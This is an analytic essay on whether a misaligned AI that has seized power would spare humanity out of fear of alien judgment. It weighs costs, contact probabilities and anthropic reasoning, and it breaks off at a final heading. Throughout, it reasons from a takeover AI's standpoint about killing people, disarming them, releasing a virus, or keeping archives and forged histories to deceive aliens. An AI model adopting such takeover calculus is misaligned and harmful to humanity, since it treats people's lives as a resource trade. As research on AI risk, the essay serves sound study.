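# Would a misaligned AI spare humanity because it expects to meet aliens?

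## The argument and how to test it

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Writers on the dangers of such systems often discuss takeover, in which AI seizes effectively all the power that Earth-originating civilisation holds. They usually expect that people would then die. A few writers have proposed a reason why even an unkind AI might spare them. An AI that spreads through space may one day meet aliens, or machines that aliens built, and these may treat it according to how it treated the species that made it. An AI that foresaw this might keep people alive out of self-interest.

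### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

In the usual account, a misaligned AI would kill people by taking the matter and energy they depend on, even if it did not hate them. Whatever an AI wants (the stock example is as many paperclips as possible), it can generally get more of it with more matter and energy. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) starts from this assumption. It is an open letter to a future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and it supposes that the reader neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms for something else.

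An AI's demand for sunlight and building material would endanger humans more than its use for the atoms in their bodies. An AI in a hurry to colonise the galaxy might build a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of collectors that captures most of the Sun's output, and Earth would freeze if this cut off its sunlight. The AI might also use Earth itself as material. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021) points out that Earth weighs almost as much as all the other rocky planets together. He expects an AI rushing to build a Dyson sphere to use Earth up, though he adds that its gravity makes it awkward to mine.

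The AI might also kill people to protect itself, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a second or try to switch off the first. Turchin thinks this motive is strongest early on, while the AI is still weak enough to stop, and that both motives fade as the AI's holdings grow and Earth becomes a trivial part of them. This timing is a problem for the argument from aliens, because the AI has most reason to kill people in its first years, and any meeting with aliens may be in the very distant future.

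### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI has goals that go on demanding resources long after the takeover, and sparing people would use up only a small share of what it has.
2. There is some chance of contact, meaning a physical meeting or an exchange of signals between the AI's domain and another power able to help or harm it.
3. That power could find out, at least roughly, whether the AI spared its makers.
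4. It would treat the AI better for having spared them.
5. The better treatment is worth more to the AI than sparing people costs, even after the AI has allowed for its doubts about premises 2 to 4.
6. The AI works this out while people are still alive, and acts on it.

The argument concludes that the AI spares people. It requires only that the AI cannot rule out aliens (premise 2), not that they exist. But proponents mostly assert premise 4 without defending it, and it is not obvious why a civilisation with no tie to humanity would care what happened to humans.

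"Sparing" here means keeping living people in existence, whether on Earth, in shelters or as uploads (people running as computer emulations of their brains). An archive of genomes and brain scans from which the AI could re-create people later does not count, because nobody is living in it. The distinction matters because an archive takes so few resources. Turchin himself asks any AI that considers it necessary to kill people to do so reversibly, by freezing or scanning their brains first. If an archive would satisfy the aliens just as well, the argument doesn't give the AI a reason to keep anyone alive once it has made one.

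Premise 6 gets some support from the fact that killing everyone is hard to undo. An AI that spares people can still kill them later, so mere uncertainty about aliens might be enough to make it wait. A reader who commented on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, writing as an AI that cares only about making "squiggles", said it would keep people until it had worked out whether they were useful, and that they should not expect its uncertainty to protect them for long. That seems right. Irreversibility gives the AI a reason to wait while it is uncertain, but it would need another reason to spare people after that.

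### A signal or a sanction

Premise 4 can hold for two quite different reasons, and writers on the subject tend to run them together.

In one version of the argument, sparing people is a signal, meaning an act that shifts an observer's belief about the actor because some kinds of actor are more likely to do it than others. Miller and colleagues suggest that treating humans well may show aliens that the AI is trustworthy and so let it escape future prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Even if the aliens don't care about humans, they want to know how the AI treats weaker parties when it could profit by harming them, perhaps because they may turn out to be weaker than the AI.

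In the other version, the AI spares people to avoid a sanction, meaning any worse treatment in response to past conduct, from a refusal to trade to an attack. Here the aliens object to the killing itself, perhaps because they have a rule against it or feel some kinship with the victims. Miller and colleagues suggest that life on Earth and life elsewhere may share an origin, in which case humanity might have distant relatives who would resent its destruction. They also suggest that aliens may already be watching Earth and may prefer the universe roughly as it is, in which case they might destroy an AI that replaced living things with paperclips.

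An objection to the signal version of the argument may not apply to the sanction version, and vice versa. Suppose the aliens can read an AI's goals and dispositions directly from its internal workings. They then have little use for a signal of whether the AI will keep its word, but they could still punish it for what it did. Or suppose the aliens are machines that killed their makers. They are unlikely to enforce a rule against doing so, but they might still prefer a partner that had shown some restraint.

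Other reasons for sparing humanity depend on people being useful to the AI when it meets aliens, rather than on anyone judging the AI. Turchin suggests that an AI might trade humans, or information about them, to alien AIs, and Miller and colleagues suggest that people could serve as ambassadors to biological species. To trade information, though, the AI could probably keep an archive instead of living people.

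### Who has made the argument

The September 2021 version of Turchin's text collects around forty arguments addressed to an AI that has already escaped control. Several involve aliens. One is the signal argument, in which remote observers take the AI's preservation of human values as evidence of its benevolence. Another is the sanction argument, in which aliens already in the Solar System have rules of conduct and might punish an AI for killing people. Turchin puts the probability that aliens are already here below 1%. He also guesses that the message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer, but that figure covers all the arguments together, with the most weight on the possibility that the AI is living in a simulation.

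He names some forerunners, including J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* (2007), whose preface urges future AIs to keep the consciences people give them because a conscience helps in cooperating with other AIs. Another is a 2016 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on his "Hail Mary" approach, which would give an AI the goal of following the lead of AIs that may exist elsewhere. Bostrom's proposal is meant for the people who build the AI and contains no argument aimed at an AI that already has other goals.

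In their letter, Miller and colleagues make the bolder claim that even a small chance of meeting aliens justifies the resources that sparing people would take. Whether it does depends on how small the chance is and how many resources are needed. One commenter called the passage on aliens laughable, and another worried that an AI moved by such reasons might keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

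Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and was more guarded about it, calling the exercise probably quixotic. He also weakened the passage about aliens who may be watching. The 2023 letter warns that exterminating life could trigger a destructive response, while his version says that the AI does not know how such aliens would interpret the replacement of humanity or large engineering works on planets and stars. Adding the engineering works undercuts the argument somewhat, because an AI would gain nothing by sparing people if it still dismantled stars and that was what the aliens objected to.

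*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft in outline form, is the most developed treatment of how a young civilisation should regard older and stronger ones. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whatever entities are powerful enough for their preferences to dominate at the largest scale, and "cosmic norms" for the rules of conduct that might hold among them. He holds that people have prudential as well as moral reasons to respect such norms, and that we could expect superintelligences to comply where the reasons are prudential. He also lists physical contact with a more advanced civilisation as one way a newcomer could come within the host's reach.

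All of this favours the argument from aliens, but Bostrom claims much less than the argument needs. He is writing for the humans who will build AI, and he does not claim that the cosmic host would punish an AI for killing its makers. He thinks such a host probably exists, but mostly on grounds that concern beings no spacecraft could meet, such as simulators, gods, and civilisations in other universes or in unreachable parts of this one. He is much less confident about aliens within the observable universe, and he allows that their existence is arguably not even likely. His "probably" therefore does not apply to premise 2.

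### Reasons that need no meeting

A causal reason for an act depends on the act's physical effects. An acausal reason depends on how a choice correlates with the choices of agents it never affects, or on those agents' predictions of it. In acausal trade, for example, two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each has worked out that the other would reciprocate. Chakrabarti gives both kinds of reason for treating humans well: it may signal trustworthiness to aliens whom the AI meets, and, if the acausal theory is correct, it is also evidence about how other powerful agents of a similar kind behave. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong essay on Bostrom's draft, also separates norms that grow out of contact from norms that arise when distant civilisations merely model one another, and it rates the latter as the most speculative mechanism.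 Turchin argues that an AI should assign a probability above one half to its world being a simulation, perhaps one built to test how it treats people. That would give the AI a causal reason to spare humanity, since whoever runs the simulation could switch the AI off, but this reason does not depend on meeting aliens in space.

The acausal arguments give no reason to spare people to an AI that considers only the physical effects of its actions. The general case for sparing people is weakest for such an AI, because it must expect that sparing them will cause something it wants. Contact with aliens is one of the few ways that could happen, so the argument from contact is worth testing on its own.

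### The test

Whether the AI has reason to spare people comes down to a comparison between what contact could make the sparing worth and what the sparing costs. On this ground the AI has reason to spare people if

**q × o × r × s > c**

where

- **q** is the chance of contact with a power able to affect the AI;
- **o** is how much likelier that power is to believe the AI spared people if it did than if it did not;
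- **r** is the chance that this belief improves the power's response, minus the chance that it worsens it;
- **s** is the share of the AI's resources that turns on the response;
- **c** is the share of the AI's resources that sparing people costs.

The left-hand side can be built up in steps, starting with the case where contact happens. If the AI spared people, the other power believes so with some probability. If the AI killed them, the power may still believe they were spared, because it was deceived or could not tell, but with a lower probability. The difference between these two probabilities is o, the amount by which sparing people raises the chance of the belief. The AI gains s if the belief helps it and loses s if the belief hurts it, and r is the probability that it helps minus the probability that it hurts. Multiplying by q accounts for the chance that contact never happens.

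The value of o ranges from 0, where the aliens cannot find out anything or the AI can fake the evidence perfectly, to 1, where they always learn the truth. The value of r can be negative, because aliens might take the survival of the AI's makers as a sign of weakness or a sign that the makers are still in charge. If that reaction were more likely, the AI would have a reason to kill its makers. The signal and the sanction both affect r. A signal makes r positive only if trustworthy AIs are more likely than untrustworthy ones to spare their makers. If both kinds spare them, which economists call pooling, the aliens learn nothing about the AI's character from its makers' survival.

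Since o, r and s cannot exceed 1, the argument can work only if q is larger than c. If contact is less likely than one in a billion and sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the argument fails whatever the aliens are like. The product also shrinks quickly when several factors are small. Four factors of one in a hundred, for example, multiply to one in a hundred million.

Turchin considers the objection that remote possibilities cancel out, because for every unlikely reason to keep people alive there is an unlikely reason to kill them, such as the chance that they rebel. In the inequality, the risk of rebellion belongs in c, along with the matter and energy that people use, and the possibility of aliens who would think worse of the AI for sparing its makers belongs in r. Turchin replies that the two sides are unequal because killing is irreversible. That is again a reason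 to wait, but it does not show that r is above zero.

The formula could mislead because it multiplies averages, and the aliens who can find out most may not be the ones who care. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of power. One always learns the truth but is indifferent to it, and the other cares a great deal but can learn nothing. The averages of o and r are both one half, so their product is one quarter. The true figure is zero, because neither kind would reward the AI for sparing anyone.

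The inequality also treats every share of resources as equally valuable. Bostrom observes that some goals are "resource-satiable", meaning that a modest amount of resources is enough to mostly achieve them. An AI with such a goal would lose little by giving up the resources needed to spare people and would badly want to avoid losing everything, so it could have reason to spare them even when the inequality doesn't hold.

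Finally, the result depends on what the AI would do instead of sparing people. The inequality compares sparing people with killing them, but the AI could also keep an archive and re-create people shortly before a meeting. Sparing people would then need enough benefit over the archive to justify the extra resources it takes, and o would measure how well aliens could tell survivors from copies. Miller and colleagues think aliens might be able to tell, either because they had picked up old radio signals from Earth or because they had been watching all along.

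## What sparing people would cost the AI

An AI that is securely in power and in no hurry could probably spare everyone for less than a billionth of what it will eventually own. Ryan Greenblatt guesses this figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The part of his guess that can be checked against cosmology holds up. But the cost c could be far higher for an AI that is still fighting for control or racing a rival.

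### The price of a short delay

Greenblatt expects an AI that ignored people to kill them as a side effect of rapid industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To prevent this, the AI would mainly have to slow its growth for a while. In comments on the post on the forum LessWrong, he describes how the AI might build at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pause where necessary while it moves people into them, and then resume building, improving the shelters as it grows richer. He thinks this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

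Greenblatt estimates that giving people an entire star a few decades later would take far less than one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the AI's resources. The AI would lose more by delaying its expansion, because galaxies continually move beyond its reach.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates how fast galaxies become unreachable. The expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Relative to the galaxies, that limit shrinks by about one light year per year. A sphere's volume shrinks by three times the fraction its radius does, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as roughly one part in 5 billion. That is about 3 galaxies a year out of some 20 billion.

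A month's delay therefore loses the AI about one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach. A year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion, so Greenblatt's bound holds even if his estimate of a month is far too low. These proportions barely change with the speed of the spacecraft, as long as it is at least 2% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that his limits may not apply if the universe's expansion isn't accelerating.

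Leaving Earth itself intact would take longer, because the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space. Greenblatt puts that delay at under three years and probably under one. At Ord's rate, a three-year delay would lose the AI six tenths of a billionth of the resources it could reach, which again fits Greenblatt's claim.

His figure for uploads is harder to accept. He suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, which corresponds to a delay of only about two days. But in the comments he says that scanning everyone would delay the AI about as long as moving them into shelters. If that is right, uploads would save it very little.

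Aliens would somewhat increase the AI's losses from delay, because a late starter loses territory to its neighbours. Suppose the AI would meet other civilisations at a border a billion light years away in every direction, and everyone spread at nearly the speed of light. A year's delay would bring the border half a light year closer, and the AI would lose about 1.5 billionths of its territory. With a month's delay, it would lose only about an eighth of a billionth.

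### When sparing people is expensive

These figures apply to an AI that already has effectively all the power. Before then, people can still defeat it, and the possible loss is much larger. If sparing people raised the AI's chance of losing power by one in a million, it would give up about a millionth of everything it could expect to own, which is five thousand times what it loses by waiting a year.

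People disagree about whether killing humans would make a takeover safer for an AI. One commenter on LessWrong argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. The commenter said that once the AI had enough robots to manage without people, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. He also pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs build up power over time. In that scenario, mass killing early on would have provoked a stronger response, and by the end it made almost no difference to the AIs' prospects. He added that an AI might want to keep some human allies for a while.

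Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that if people saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would mount a desperate resistance, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He thinks disarming people without killing them would probably be harder than killing them. This is a serious problem for the low estimate, since the plan to put everyone in shelters requires eight billion people to go into them. The AI could do this at little risk if it had already disarmed every state, but otherwise it might find it easier to kill people with a virus.

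Some of the risk would remain after the takeover, because survivors might still build the rival superintelligence that Turchin has in mind. If aliens did arrive, people with a grievance might also side with them, just when they could hurt the AI most. The AI could reduce these risks by giving people less freedom. It could guard them closely, or run them as uploads on its own computers, where they would have almost no means of rebelling.

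A race between AIs could also turn a short delay into a large loss. For example, two AIs of equal size might each double their industry every month and eventually divide the universe in proportion to what they have built. If one paused for a month to spare people, it would end up with half as much industry as the other, and its share would fall from a half to a third. The two could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, and Greenblatt treats racing as an exception only where the AIs fail to coordinate.

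Impatience increases the loss from sparing people in much the same way. An AI that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08% of its total by starting a month late, which is about 50 million times what a patient AI would lose. The impatient AI would also place almost no value on good treatment by aliens in the distant future, so it would have less to gain from sparing people.

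### A tiny fraction or a whole galaxy

Even if none of these exceptions applies, an AI that gives up a billionth of 20 billion galaxies gives up 20 galaxies. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Greenblatt treats "slight caring" as if it meant giving up a slight share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cares slightly about people, and much more about what it could build with a galaxy, will take the galaxy. It would set aside a small share for people only if each additional galaxy were worth less to it than the last, or if it valued variety.

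Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, which would make the AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much that turns out to be. He thinks people care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour but thought it a bad fit for a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. Another commenter objected that a mind so insensitive to scale would lose many of its general capabilities. Greenblatt replied that advanced minds need not value matter in proportion to its amount.

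Ord's figures show how much an AI that values matter in proportion to its quantity would have to care about people to spare them. He estimates that there are between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> reachable stars. A month's delay loses about one in 60 billion of them, or roughly two stars for each person alive on the low estimate and 200 on the high one.

A reader of the Redwood Research version offered an example that fails this test. The AI in the example loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would kill all eight billion people, because it would lose at least 2,000 units per person by waiting a month. The reader concluded that it would instead slow its expansion to avoid killing them, because their lives are worth more to it than the solar system and much less than everything in reach.

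Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, makes a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere just large enough to keep Earth lit would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks.

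I think the critics are right that a low price is no reason to expect kindness.

The argument from aliens is less vulnerable to this objection, because it offers the AI something in return. Arnault would presumably pay $77 for insurance that was worth $100 to him. The AI would give up galaxies and hopes to receive galaxies later, so it can compare the two directly. If sparing people means giving up 20 galaxies and improves its expected treatment by 40, it gains 20 on net, regardless of how big a galaxy is. If the expected improvement is only 10, it should refuse, however small a fraction of its resources 10 galaxies may be.

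A low c therefore helps the argument only by lowering the bar that the expected benefit has to clear.

### Cheaper substitutes

An AI that spares people as an investment will look for a cheaper way to get the same return. It has several:

- **An archive.** If records of a sample of people are enough, the AI hardly needs to slow down.
- **Paused uploads.** The AI scans everyone but runs nobody until it meets someone who values them. Greenblatt agrees that an upload who never runs again is dead, but he thinks running some is so cheap that any motive at all would be enough.
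- **Re-creation at contact.** The AI makes new people from its records shortly before the meeting, and perhaps forges a history for them.
- **A remnant.** The AI keeps a few thousand people in a shelter, which spares it the work of moving billions.

The AI could also do good to someone else instead of sparing humans. The reader who proposed the example with stars doubted that many aliens would be so sad about the loss of humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. If aliens care about welfare in general, the AI could create those beings later, when it would no longer lose anything by a delay.

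Which substitutes would work depends on what the aliens want. Aliens who study extinct species might be content with an archive. One commenter suggested that some aliens would prefer a pristine copy in storage to a population that had changed over millions of years in poor conditions, and that stored copies would appeal to the widest range of buyers. Greenblatt countered that aliens who cared about people's own wishes would object to anything people consider as bad as death. If the aliens punish killing itself, neither an archive nor a remnant would help, because the AI would still have killed billions. If they care about living things generally, the AI would have to preserve Earth, not just shelter humans.

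The AI should therefore compare sparing everyone with the act that would satisfy the aliens with the fewest resources. Suppose that sparing everyone would bring the AI an expected benefit of one billionth of its resources, but would delay it by a month, losing it one part in 60 billion. The benefit is 60 times the loss, so sparing everyone is much better for the AI than killing everyone and keeping nothing. Now suppose that an archive would take almost no resources and bring 99% of the same benefit. Keeping people alive would add only the last 1%, which is one part in 100 billion of the AI's resources. That is less than the AI would lose from the delay, so it makes the archive and lets everyone die.

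## How likely contact is, and when it would come

On present knowledge, the chance of contact, q, is between a few percent and near certainty. The range is wide because nobody knows how often life begins, and because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Even a few percent is tens of millions of times larger than the billionth of its resources that a secure AI might give up to spare everyone. Contact is probably at least hundreds of millions of years away.

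### From an expected number to a chance

Suppose other powers arise independently of one another, and the expected number within the AI's reach is λ. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>, which is about 10% when λ is 0.1, 63% when λ is 1, and 95% when λ is 3.

The formula assumes that the AI knows how common civilisations are. Suppose instead that it is 90% sure there are none within reach, and thinks that otherwise there would be about 30. The expected number is still 3, but the chance of meeting anyone is only 10%, because the average comes entirely from the unlikely case where there are about 30.

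Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) use the same point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to explain why the sky looks empty. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that emptiness and the many estimates implying a galaxy full of aliens. Those estimates usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Most writers use a single best guess for each factor.

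Sandberg and colleagues show the error with a toy example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for every factor gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

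They then did the same with real estimates, drawing each factor of the Drake equation at random from published values. The median result was 100 civilisations in the galaxy and the mean was 53 million. Yet 30% of the results were below one, and about 10% were so low that humanity would be alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 20%.

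Sandberg and colleagues think that the literature is too confident, above all about the origin of life. They treat life's origin as a chemical accident that happens at some rate in each volume of suitable material. The volume alone could vary by 20 orders of magnitude, depending on whether life can start anywhere in an ocean or only in thin films near hot rock. Including the rate and the time available, they put the uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook reports that their own ranges give a 38% chance of fewer than one other civilisation in the observable universe. The lack of any sign of aliens should raise that figure. In their questions and answers on *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg and colleagues stress that they claim only that humanity could be alone, not that it is.

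None of these figures is q. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations are detectable at one moment, but an AI that lasts billions of years could also meet civilisations that don't exist yet. However, a civilisation that dies out before the AI reaches it can't help or harm the AI.

### The expanding-civilisations model

The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues reach a very different estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They model only "grabby" civilisations, which spread through space quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy. These are easier to study than quiet civilisations because anyone nearby could see them.

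The model assumes that evolution had to pass several "hard steps" to produce a technological civilisation. A step is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>, so doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 64 if there are six.

Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. On the rare planets where every step finishes in time, the steps and the time left over at the end tend to be about equally long. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, and this implies about four hard steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which implies about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate for the power that applies to regions of space, and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

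The same law makes humanity look strangely early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If six hard steps are needed, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear around small, long-lived stars in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

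Their explanation is that civilisations have a deadline for appearing. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, no new ones can arise later in the territory they hold. Any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must then have arisen early, as humanity did.

In the model, expanding civilisations appear in each region at a rate that rises as a power of time, and each grows at a constant speed until it runs into another. The model has three numbers to estimate: the power, the overall rate of appearance, and the speed. The power comes from the hard steps. For the rate, Hanson and colleagues assume that today's date is a typical date for an expanding civilisation to begin, and that humanity is equally likely to hold any rank among them. These assumptions require only that humanity had some chance of expanding.

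Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilisations, if they exist, grow at more than half the speed of light, because people don't see any. Leaving aside the expansion of space, suppose that a civilisation started a billion light years away. If it grows at a tenth of the speed of light, its light arrives nine billion years before its ships do, and throughout that time it would appear as a huge and growing patch in the sky. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the ships arrive only about 110 million years after the light. A fast expander would therefore already have taken most of the places from which it could be seen.

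With these values, expanding civilisations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, including small ones. If that territory were a sphere, its border would be roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light years from where the civilisation began.

The time until a meeting depends on the power and the speed of growth. With a power of 6 and growth at half the speed of light, a civilisation that set out from Earth would have a 25% chance of meeting another within about 490 million years and a 75% chance within 2.2 billion. With a power of 12 and growth at three quarters of the speed of light, those times fall to about 190 million and 880 million years. In both cases, the chance of a meeting in the first few million years is below 1%.

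If Hanson and colleagues are right, q is close to 1. But they in effect assume that other expanders exist and then work out where they must be, so their result is only as strong as the argument from earliness. Another kind of deadline would explain earliness just as well. Cook mentions false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If that were the deadline, earliness would give an AI no reason to seek a good reputation.

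Hard steps alone support the opposite conclusion, that intelligent life is rare. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall argue this from the timing of evolutionary transitions on Earth, in a paper that Hanson and colleagues cite. The two positions are compatible, since Hanson and colleagues also estimate only about one expanding civilisation per million galaxies. Hard steps show that any given planet will probably fail to produce intelligent life, but not whether there are enough planets to make up for those odds.

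### Reasoning from one's own existence

People can only find themselves on a planet where life succeeded. Whether that is evidence that life is common depends on which of two rules we follow.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. A hypothesis gains support if a large *share* of the group would see what that person sees. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the person should reason as if chosen at random from all *possible* observers, so a hypothesis gains support if a large *number* of observers would see the same thing.

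A small example shows how much this matters. Consider three universes, each equally likely to begin with:

- In the **latecomer** universe, one civilisation arises early and 99 arise much later around long-lived stars. Nobody expands.
- In the **deadline** universe, ten civilisations arise early, and expansion then prevents any more.
- In the **barren** universe, one civilisation arises early and none arise later, because planets around long-lived stars cannot support advanced life.

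Humanity finds that it is early and that its sky is empty. Suppose every early civilisation in all three universes would find the same, and the reference class is all civilisations.

| Universe | Share like humanity | Number like humanity | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latecomer | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.5% | 8% |
| Deadline | 10 in 10 | 10 | 50% | 83% |
| Barren | 1 in 1 | 1 | 50% | 8% |

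SSA and SIA both make the latecomer universe less likely. But SSA doesn't distinguish between the deadline universe and the barren one, since humanity would be entirely typical in either. SIA makes the deadline universe ten times as likely as the barren one because it contains ten times as many civilisations like ours.

Cook's criticism of the expanding-civilisations model rests on much the same comparison. He argues that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, and that anyone who uses it should also consider that long-lived stars may have no habitable planets. Humanity would then not be early, and no deadline would be needed to explain its timing. Cook built his own model, with ranges for the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the habitability of planets, and the speed of expansion. Under SSA, he found an 85% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Starting assumptions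 more favourable to life lowered this to 64%, and less favourable ones raised it to 92%. Under SIA, the chance was below 0.1% in every case.

He also accuses Hanson and colleagues of switching reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they find humanity early by comparing it with civilisations on planets of every kind. Humanity isn't especially early compared with civilisations on Earth-like planets alone, because stars like the Sun will mostly have stopped forming within some tens of billions of years. If both comparisons include long-lived planets, our living on a short-lived one is evidence that there are few hard steps, which would largely remove the puzzle of why we are early. Hanson praised the analysis but disputed this charge in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

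Cook's own figure under SSA isn't very stable either, because it depends heavily on whether planets around red dwarfs can support complex life. Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that make up most long-lived stars. Planets warm enough for liquid water must orbit them closely, where one side may always face the star and flares may hit the planet. In a version of the model with very broad starting ranges, Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. The chance of being alone was 59%, and fell to 40% if he assumed only that Earth is outside any expander's territory, rather than that no expander is visible. Evidence of complex life on a red dwarf's planet would therefore raise q considerably for someone who uses SSA.

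SIA gives much more confident answers. Lukas Finnveden illustrates this in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) with the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the observable universe. If civilisations arose once per 10<sup>10</sup> stars, there would be a trillion of them, and some would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now. If they arose once per 10<sup>20</sup> stars, there would be about 100, and it would not be very surprising if none had arrived. If they arose once per 10<sup>30</sup> stars, humanity would almost certainly be alone. We see no aliens, which rules out the first case. SIA then makes the second case ten billion times as likely as the third, because the second contains that many times more civilisations like ours.

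Under SIA, civilisations should be about as common as they can be without making the empty sky too surprising. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, applies SIA to expanding life in the same way, using humanity's existence at the present date to limit how common such life can be. In Finnveden's full model, other civilisations will on average already hold 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrives. In the comments, he was more confident in a looser range, saying that aliens would occupy between 30% and 95% of space if humanity never expanded.

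The main objection to SIA is that it leads to such strong conclusions. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* extends the reasoning to panspermia, the spread of life from one star to another. If a galaxy with panspermia has ten billion times as many planets with life as one without it, SIA puts the odds that humanity lives in such a galaxy at ten billion to one. Neighbours might then be much closer than Hanson and colleagues suppose. But it seems wrong that anyone could become so sure of this by reasoning alone, and the emptiness of the Milky Way counts against the conclusion.

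An AI can arrive at a fairly high q without settling the dispute. Suppose it gives SIA only a 10% chance of being the right rule, gives SSA the rest, and accepts Cook's least favourable figure under SSA, a 92% chance of being alone. The chance that expanding civilisations exist in the observable universe is then about 17%. If it gives the two rules equal weight and uses Cook's middle figure, the chance is about 57%.

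Finnveden points out that several decision theories lead to the same choices as SIA without any claim about probabilities. Under these theories, an agent counts the effects of all the copies of itself that would choose the same way, and there are more copies if civilisations are common. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that considers only the physical effects of its own act, which has to rely on the probabilities alone.

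### Who can ever meet

Civilisations in the observable universe may still be too far apart to meet. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years applies to each civilisation, so two that set out today at nearly the speed of light can meet only if their home galaxies are now less than 33 billion light years apart. At half the speed of light, each can reach only half as far, so their galaxies must be less than 16.5 billion light years apart.

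The region that Earth can still affect is about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume, according to Cook. If the AI and another civilisation both expand at nearly the speed of light, they can meet from twice as far away, which multiplies the volume by eight, to about 36% of the observable universe. If there is on average one other expanding civilisation in a volume the size of the observable universe, and it sets out now, the expected number that the AI could meet is 0.36, and the chance of being able to meet at least one is about 30%. If both expand at half the speed of light, the expected number is 0.045 and the chance is about 4%.

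How far a civilisation can spread also depends on when it starts. Finnveden calculates that one that began five billion years ago could reach 2.7 times the volume that humanity can, and so travel about 40% farther. One that begins ten billion years from now could reach only 15% of humanity's volume, travelling about half as far. After about 100 billion years, nobody will be able to travel outside their own group of galaxies. The Milky Way's group has a little over 50 members, so an AI that had met no one by then could only meet powers that arose in those galaxies.

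Even in an infinite universe, q counts only the civilisations close enough to meet. If they are common enough to be close, they will also arrive relatively soon. Cook describes one universe that fits humanity's observations especially well, with about 7,000 expanding civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe. Light from one of them would probably reach Earth within about 1.5 billion years. If there were only 150 in that volume, the median wait would be 20 billion years.

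### Neighbours who stay quiet

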